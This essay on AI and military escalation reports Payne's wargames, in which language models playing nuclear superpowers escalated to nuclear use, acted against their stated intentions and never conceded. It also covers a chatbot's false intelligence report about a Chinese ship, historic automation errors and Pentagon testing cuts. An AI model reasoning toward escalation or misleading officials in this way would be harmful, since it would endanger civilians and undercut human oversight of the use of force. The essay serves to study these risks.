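Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, designed a longer contest in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

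Each turn, a model first assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

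Each model took part from 14 positions, 12 against other models and two against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or higher) | Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, chosen |
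| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games and the level of strategic threats in 16. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly.

The real rate of tactical nuclear use may be lower than 20 games in 21, because Payne's scale places a threat of strategic strikes (850) above the actual use of tactical weapons (450). A model that issued such a threat without firing anything would count as having passed the tactical level. In one game, Claude's reasoning described a strategic threat as a step short of actual nuclear use.

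Even a much lower rate of nuclear use would be hard to reconcile with how people have behaved. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If leaders used nuclear weapons in half of all crises between nuclear powers, the chance of five such crises passing without nuclear use would be only about 3%. Payne suggests that the models may lack the visceral fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also considers the possibility that human restraint has never faced enough pressure to break. There have been too few real crises to rule this out, but they provide no evidence that these models are good substitutes for human leaders.

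### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had explicit deadlines, which changed how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games it usually held back, and it lost all four against other models. Under a deadline it won six games out of eight, and its median peak level of escalation rose from 175, close to nuclear signalling, to 900, beyond the threat of strategic strikes. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, but it went from winning all six of its open-ended games to winning two of six with deadlines.

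GPT-5.2 passed the tactical level in one of its six positions in open-ended games and in all eight of its positions in deadline games. If those nine cases had been distributed at random among the 14 positions, they would have included all eight deadline positions only about 0.3% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although this calculation treats the positions as independent, and the two sides of a game are not.

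Opponents often failed to predict the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large territorial lead on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets. The accident rule turned this into full strategic war.

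As in the race models, restraint is harder to sustain when both sides know when the contest will end. On the last turn, players have no later response to fear, and a losing player has no other chance to recover.

An AI breakthrough would rarely have such a definite date. A rival's programme planned for 12 months may take three years or never succeed, and leaders who doubt the timetable have more reason to wait. Payne's result applies best to a government that believes the breakthrough will come by a particular date, whether or not it is right.

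### The fear of a first strike

One of Payne's deadline scenarios dealt with the fear of a surprise attack. In it, Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose full strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn. This was the only time any model deliberately chose the highest level of escalation. GPT-5.2 also reached that level in this scenario, but only because the accident rule escalated its choice of a final nuclear warning.

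The same fear led to a different move when Claude played Gemini. By turn 4, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for preparations to attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In a different scenario, Claude described the same kind of spiral but chose a major nuclear escalation because it thought backing down would invite challenges from other rivals.

The player also mattered as much as the situation in a scenario about defending an alliance. Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic threats in a game that ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A researcher who had used only one of these pairings could have reported that alliance crises are very dangerous or quite safe, depending on the pairing.

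### How much came from the instructions?

In Payne's study, the scenarios with deadlines dealt with matters such as the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike, whereas the open-ended ones were mostly about alliances and shifts in power. GPT-5.2 may therefore have escalated because the stakes were higher, because time was short, or for both reasons. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate these explanations, though he thinks the consistency of the results points to the deadlines. Running every scenario both with and without a known last turn would test this, and would cost little with language models.

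The scenario texts also contained some of the reasoning that the models later produced. In games about a shift in power, the rising side's instructions included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again." Models in all of these games then reasoned about a closing window of opportunity. This shows that a language model can build a strategy around a warning in its instructions, but it is weak evidence that the model would have inferred the danger from the balance of forces alone.

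The same problem affects Gemini's apparent use of the "madman theory," Richard Nixon's idea that an unpredictable leader frightens opponents into concessions. Gemini often described unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the instructions described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, so some of this behavior may have come from the assigned role rather than from Gemini itself. Gemini did behave more erratically than Claude and GPT-5.2. Its actions matched its stated intentions only about half the time, compared with roughly three-quarters for the other two.

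The rules could also reward a nuclear attack. Two deadline games ended on their last turn with a nuclear strike that won the game outright. A president with cities to lose would not have the same reason to gamble on the last turn as a model trying to win the game. In the first-strike game, by contrast, even a successful surprise attack was worse than peace.

Some of the differences between models may nevertheless be stable. In an earlier tournament, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne sees striking parallels with the nuclear games, although the earlier study used an older generation of models. It is the closest thing to a replication so far,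 but it comes from the same research group and its game did not involve nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, this time with a long and bitter border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why such games escalate and that researchers should find out. A model might escalate because its training data include much Cold War strategy, because its instructions give it a hawkish role, or because the scoring rewards conquest. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people reward harmless answers, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Each explanation implies a different remedy.

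### Letting a machine advise or decide

Language models are a doubtful guide to what a president would do, but these games also show how the models themselves behave, which matters if an army asks one for advice in a crisis. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for analysis and crisis planning, though nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. A model that recommends escalation under time pressure could still influence a tired official who has only minutes to check its advice.

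In a wargame for the 2020 RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, human players commanded forces that could act by themselves. The hypothetical future conflict set China against the United States and its allies. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

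A government that doesn't need faster reactions still has a reason to delegate to machines as a signal, because a threat may be more believable if the side making it is less able to change its mind. In survey experiments cited by Payne, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state that feared falling behind might therefore automate its retaliation to convince a rival that an attack would fail, but it would also be exposed to the system's false alarms.

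The machines in the 2020 game were imaginary, so its designers had to decide how they would behave toward the human players. Payne's games used real models, with no human commanders to overrule them. An experiment closer to actual use would give some officers a language model as an adviser and compare their decisions with those of officers without one, to see whether the model made them hastier. It would also sometimes make the model's advice wrong and vary how much time the officers had, to see whether extra time helped them catch its mistakes.

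Until someone runs such trials with the model and procedures an army intends to use, the most practical result of Payne's study is its conclusion that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 passed the tactical nuclear level from one position in six, and an evaluator who saw only those games might have approved it as a cautious adviser. With a deadline, the same model passed that level every time.

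## Fast systems in use: errors and the time to catch them

Armed forces and stock exchanges have relied on fast automated systems for decades, so some of the evidence about speed comes from mistakes they have made in use. The useful details in each case are what the machine did, how long people had to check it, who noticed the error and what happened next.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

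In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

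An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site summarizing CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the incident almost started a war.

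The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer has some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of trained analysts who have compared several sources. For a while, the analyst's superiors were unknowingly acting on AI output, though nobody had authorised a machine to make a military decision.

The account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. All four said the military moved towards an interception, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the claim that armed personnel were preparing to board to only two of them. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the incident. It did not respond to CNN, and in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost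 Started War With China*, a department official later said that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but the material they released did not independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

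Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there is too little public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to fighting, since even the ship's name and the exact date remain secret.

American intelligence made a similar mistake long before chatbots. In the summer of 1993 it claimed that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such chemicals. The affair angered China, but those weeks had given the two governments time to settle the dispute without a forced boarding.

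A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only about 670 km in a day, so American forces could probably have spent a day checking the manifest and still caught up with it. The hurry in 2026 came from the people and procedures involved. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and other officials said that no single set of rules governs how to check AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. The Pentagon was also pushing AI into nearly all of its work, partly because it feared falling behind China. If CNN's account is right, that fear helped to spread the kind of tool that nearly caused a clash with China.

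### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had far less time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

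The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles used around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had also included little about false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

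The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot feared being shot first and fired at the radar, which belonged to his own side. He damaged it but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the army had told its batteries to keep their launchers on standby. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it launched at once. The standby order let people control when the launchers were ready but did not give them a separate decision to fire.

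In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. They suited a heavy missile attack, which would leave operators no time to think, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that this gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, three million opportunities would produce three errors on average. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

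### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. A US missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and the leadership would need much of that time, so Petrov had only a few minutes.

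Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, much like the glint that Altmann and Sauer fear could set off a swarm of drones.

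In the earlier example of a warning system, leaders who heard an alarm should have put the chance of a real attack at about 17%. Suppose Petrov had started from that figure, and believed that one in a hundred real attacks and half of all false alarms would initially show so few missiles. His estimate would have fallen to about 0.4%. A few minutes were enough because he could use them to consider how an American attack would probably look, which the satellites did not measure.

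The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Much of what we know comes from interviews he gave years later. He had no authority to launch missiles, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that there were further checks between Petrov's report and any retaliation. But those checks would also have taken time, and if Petrov had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had to decide under much greater pressure. They later reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log that night.

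### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

People sometimes have no time to intervene. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and then largely recovered.

The American market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor's computer program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed an index of 500 leading companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

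High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold them, often to each other. Their resales increased the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target would be to sell 9,000. If the firms doubled the volume by trading with each other, the target would rise to 18,000, even though there were no new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

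At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares took several minutes longer to recover, and a few briefly traded for a cent or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Some traders and economists dispute how much of the crash the large sale caused, but few doubt that programs reacting to each other made it worse.

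A "flash war" would be a similar loop between weapons, such as the two hostile swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe. Each program would follow its instructions, and the two governments might not learn of the battle until it was over.

The analogy fails most clearly in how the crash ended. The exchange could stop every trader at once, but nobody can do that to two hostile armies. Even with a hotline between capitals, two officials must answer it and reach an agreement, which takes far longer than five seconds. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, whereas an army cannot undo the sinking of a ship. Low prices help to end a crash by attracting buyers, but losses in battle may make a government more determined to fight.

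Other differences make a flash war less likely. Trading programs all see the same prices almost instantly and can place new orders for as long as they have money, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. A clash between two swarms might therefore end within minutes, leaving each government to decide whether to send more forces. That would be a dangerous crisis, but people would have some time to stop it from becoming a war.

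A state could design its weapons to stop after a first exchange of fire and wait for a human order. The enemy might keep shooting during the pause. A state can accept that risk more easily if it would lose only a few drones than if it might lose the missiles it needs for retaliation.

### AI and targeting in the Iran war

In the war the United States began against Iran in late February 2026, its military used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time, according to press reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Official information is scarce. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets. He insisted that people approved the strikes.

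Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack relied partly on Anthropic's tools, just after President Trump had declared that the government would stop using them.

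It is impossible to tell from the number of strikes alone whether people reviewed the targets carefully. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had much longer to check each one, because staff can work in parallel and armies prepare many targets long before a war. If a proper check took 30 minutes, 63 people could examine 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift.

One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries reporting by Bloomberg. Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. Military Times cites CNN's sources, who similarly said that Central Command had created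 the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that staff missed an intelligence analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who attributed the disaster to human failures rather than AI. This account can be reconciled with those that blame AI. If people let a record go out of date and others then trusted software that used it, an investigator could reasonably blame either the people or their reliance on the software. The Pentagon's report would help settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-October 2026. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while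 the Pentagon publicly called it ongoing.

The mistake at Minab could have been found before the war began, so a lack of time during the campaign cannot fully explain it. A fast campaign could still have made it harder to catch. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated records. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of such errors would miss one, but if they are rushed and catch only 40%, they would miss three. No public evidence shows how thoroughly anyone reviewed the targets in Iran, so we cannot tell how much the campaign's speed contributed.

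### When faster analysis helps

People also make mistakes when a machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. He had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude might have warned him in time.

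A similar chance to catch an error arose in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for incoming missiles. The ship fired at two jets within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Both airmen in the jet that was hit ejected and survived. A legal officer elsewhere in the carrier group noticed that one of the supposed missiles carried the marking for a friendly aircraft. But the officer in charge of the group's battle watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports. Navy investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). An automatic alert about the friendly marking could have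 reached everyone involved at once.

Faster paperwork can also free time for thinking. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that builds AI tools with military units. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he describes a tool that cut the time to report an incident from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, which gave officials more time to coordinate a response. If they spent five of the saved minutes checking the report, they would still finish more than 13 minutes sooner. However, Hetrick's team built the tool, and its users were handling security for the football World Cup, where no enemy army was trying to deceive their sensors.

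The military episodes have something in common that supports this optimistic case. Information that could have corrected the error usually existed somewhere:

| Episode | Time to decide | Information that contradicted the error | Who used it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | A few minutes | Ground radars and the small number of missiles | Petrov |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Under four minutes | The ship's own altitude records | Nobody |
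| British Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | The wider air picture, which the battery could not see | Nobody |
| American jets, 2024 | Minutes at most | Friendly markings on a screen elsewhere in the group | Nobody, for the first jet |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public | The original intelligence about the cargo | Officials, just before the boarding |
| Iranian school, 2026 | Not public | An analyst's note, according to press reports | Nobody |

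Software that gets such information to the right person could prevent some of these errors, perhaps without giving anyone more time. But it has to draw on a separate source. If a chatbot both identifies a ship's cargo and summarises the evidence for that identification, an officer's reading of the summary is not a second check, so someone still has to look at the manifest.

### Errors that never become public

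These incidents are a biased sample. The military investigates an error most thoroughly when somebody dies, and classifies much of what it learns. If an analyst notices a chatbot's mistake and deletes it, journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Errors that nobody notices also stay out of the record, including some that may have led to action. Mistaken attacks on allies are easier to confirm than mistaken attacks on enemies, because allies share their records with each other. The news also rarely covers cases where a tool prevents a bad strike.

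The bias could make fast systems look more or less dangerous than they are. One of CNN's sources said that the false report about the ship was not an isolated case, but did not say how many others there were. If analysts had written 100,000 reports with AI that year, 50 near-disasters would imply a much higher risk than one, but either figure would need to be compared with the error rate for reports that people wrote without AI. Inspectors with the unrestricted access that the senators requested could begin to count the errors in both kinds of report.

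## Procurement and test records: fielding before testing

Procurement orders, staffing figures and test results give some idea of how often governments field weapons before testing them properly, but much less idea of whether they do so because they fear a rival.

### The Pentagon's order to hurry

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a six-page strategy ordering the American armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026; the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). In it, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

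He gave priority to seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents to assist with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. GenAI.mil offers commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. The deadlines are short:

| What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|
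| Officials who refuse a request for data from the AI office must justify it | 7 days |
| Each service, command and agency names at least three more projects to speed up | 30 days |
| The newest commercial AI models reach military users | 30 days after public release |
| Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| The seven leading projects give their first demonstrations | 6 months |

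Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean making a system do what its operators intend, but he may have meant agreement among officials.

Hegseth also named testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on security approval, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board is to meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law. It cannot waive operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, because Congress requires it. The board has more freedom with software, including chatbots, one of which set off the false alarm about a Chinese ship. Hegseth wants new chatbots in use within a month of their release.

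An order to hurry does not prove that anyone skipped a test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, closely examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding.

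Some of these projects were at an early stage, and the teams that identified risks had at least looked for them. The doubt about monitoring is more worrying, because an army that shortens its trials relies on monitoring to find faults after fielding.

### When early fielding makes sense

Hegseth's judgment about the two risks could be right. Suppose full trials of a new system would take two years. If war breaks out in that time, a working system has a value of 100 to the army, while a faulty one has a value of -60 because troops rely on it and it fails. The chance of a serious fault is 40%, and repairing it after fielding subtracts 5.

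If war comes, having the untested system is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 on average. The expected repair bill is 0.4 × 5 = 2, with or without a war. Early fielding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of war during the two years is above 2/36, or about 6%.

| Chance of a serious fault | Early fielding pays if the chance of war exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 65% | never |

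A rival's breakthrough could make early fielding more attractive by raising the chance of war, or by making a working system more valuable if war comes. But whether to field early depends even more on how likely a fault is, and a government learns that mainly by testing. Partial trials that can distinguish a 20% chance of a fault from a 60% chance may be worth a few months' delay, even in an emergency.

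### Fewer people to check the results

Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees such trials. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week.

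| Staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Civilians actually in post | 82 | 30 |
| Military personnel | 12 | 15 |

The cut removed about three-quarters of the office's civilian posts on paper and nearly two-thirds of the civilians working there. The figure of 126 posts comes from Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on GAO's work, and the count of people in post comes from The Washington Times (2025). The office's budget was cut by almost 80%, according to a letter to the Pentagon on the U.S. Senate's website (2026).

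Hegseth said he cut the office because it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and because the cut could save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention AI, China or any other rival. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said the cut might speed up fielding but would sacrifice an independent check.

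The army, navy and air force still run their own trials, but fewer outsiders can now tell Congress that a trial was too easy or that a weapon failed it. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff reported that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. The office had 173 programmes on its list in 2025. Even if all 30 civilians assessed weapons, each would have nearly six programmes, compared with about two each for the 82 people previously in post.

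These staff warned GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. Military Times reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026.

GAO did not trace a particular faulty weapon to the cut. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) notes that weapons purchasing has been on GAO's list of high-risk government activities since 1990, long before the cut. Weak testing is thus partly an old problem, which makes it harder to attribute to competition over AI.

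### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Many people inside and outside the Pentagon mistakenly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A weapon must work as intended in realistic conditions, stay within a set area and allow people to stop it. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what the system is doing and provide clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before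 development begins and again before fielding.

Some weapons are exempt from that senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Fear of a rival's breakthrough might create such a need, and the public might never learn of the waiver. Lawfare notes that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has largely not been forthcoming about which weapons the policy has affected.

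The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the directive. Trump complained in it that competitors were deploying AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He also ordered officials to ensure that American systems are reliable and controllable, and to develop standard ways to test them. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' control.

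The deadline for the update was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, so the 2023 rules remained in force at least until then. A revision would not necessarily weaken them. Trump also ordered annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* links to how fast AI is changing. The 2023 rules may well need new tests for systems built around language models.

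The Pentagon's targeting doctrine links rivals' AI to delegation more directly. A version approved in April 2026 predicts that adversaries' progress in AI, together with the speed of future warfare, may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The prediction appears in a chapter about the future, and the doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

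### Replicator

American officials had already tried to buy autonomous weapons quickly because of China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year on it for two years.

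When the two years ended in August 2025, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that autumn that some were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control many different kinds of drone at once.

Trials of the US Navy's drone boats went badly too. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in July 2025, and another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. People familiar with the trials blamed software failures and human error. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that managed Replicator, had bought technology for the tests and suspended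 a software contract afterwards.

Replicator therefore fits only part of the argument about haste. Fear of China led the Pentagon to set an ambitious deadline, but officials did not send thousands of untested drones to the Pacific to meet it. Trials continued and exposed serious faults, and factories could not deliver what the plan required. Fearon argues that a new idea needs production lines and exercises before it becomes a military capability, and this applies to the side in a hurry as well as to the side with the breakthrough.

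The Pentagon has since set itself another deadline. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. The command is supposed to reach a first level of readiness by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Missile defence before it was ready

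The American system for shooting down intercontinental missiles has a much longer record. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The next month, North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan.

In January 2002 Defense Secretary Rumsfeld exempted the Missile Defense Agency from the Pentagon's normal process for setting requirements and approving purchases, so that it could field equipment early and improve it later. An interceptor failed in a flight test on 11 December 2002. Six days later President Bush announced that the first interceptors would be in service in 2004.

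The agency lowered the first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004 without having tried another interception. In the next two attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. From then until the end of 2023, the system hit its target in seven of ten attempts, which makes seven of 12 since fielding when the two failed launches are included. Both counts exclude a test in which the target itself failed. The crews had advantages they would lack in a war, such as knowing roughly when the target would appear.

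The worst problem was with a newer version of the part that steers into the enemy warhead. The agency began fielding this version in 2008, but it failed both of its flight tests in 2010 and did not hit a target until 2014. GAO reported that the cost of demonstrating that it worked and repairing the units already delivered rose from $236 million to more than $1 billion.

Firing several interceptors at each missile helps less if they share a fault. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a design fault that makes every interceptor miss, and otherwise each has an 80% chance of hitting. One interceptor then hits 56% of the time. If the misses were independent, at least one of four would hit 96% of the time, but with the shared fault this falls to 70%. Buying more copies of an untested weapon therefore gives an army little protection against a serious design fault, and the same is true of a thousand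 drones running the same software.

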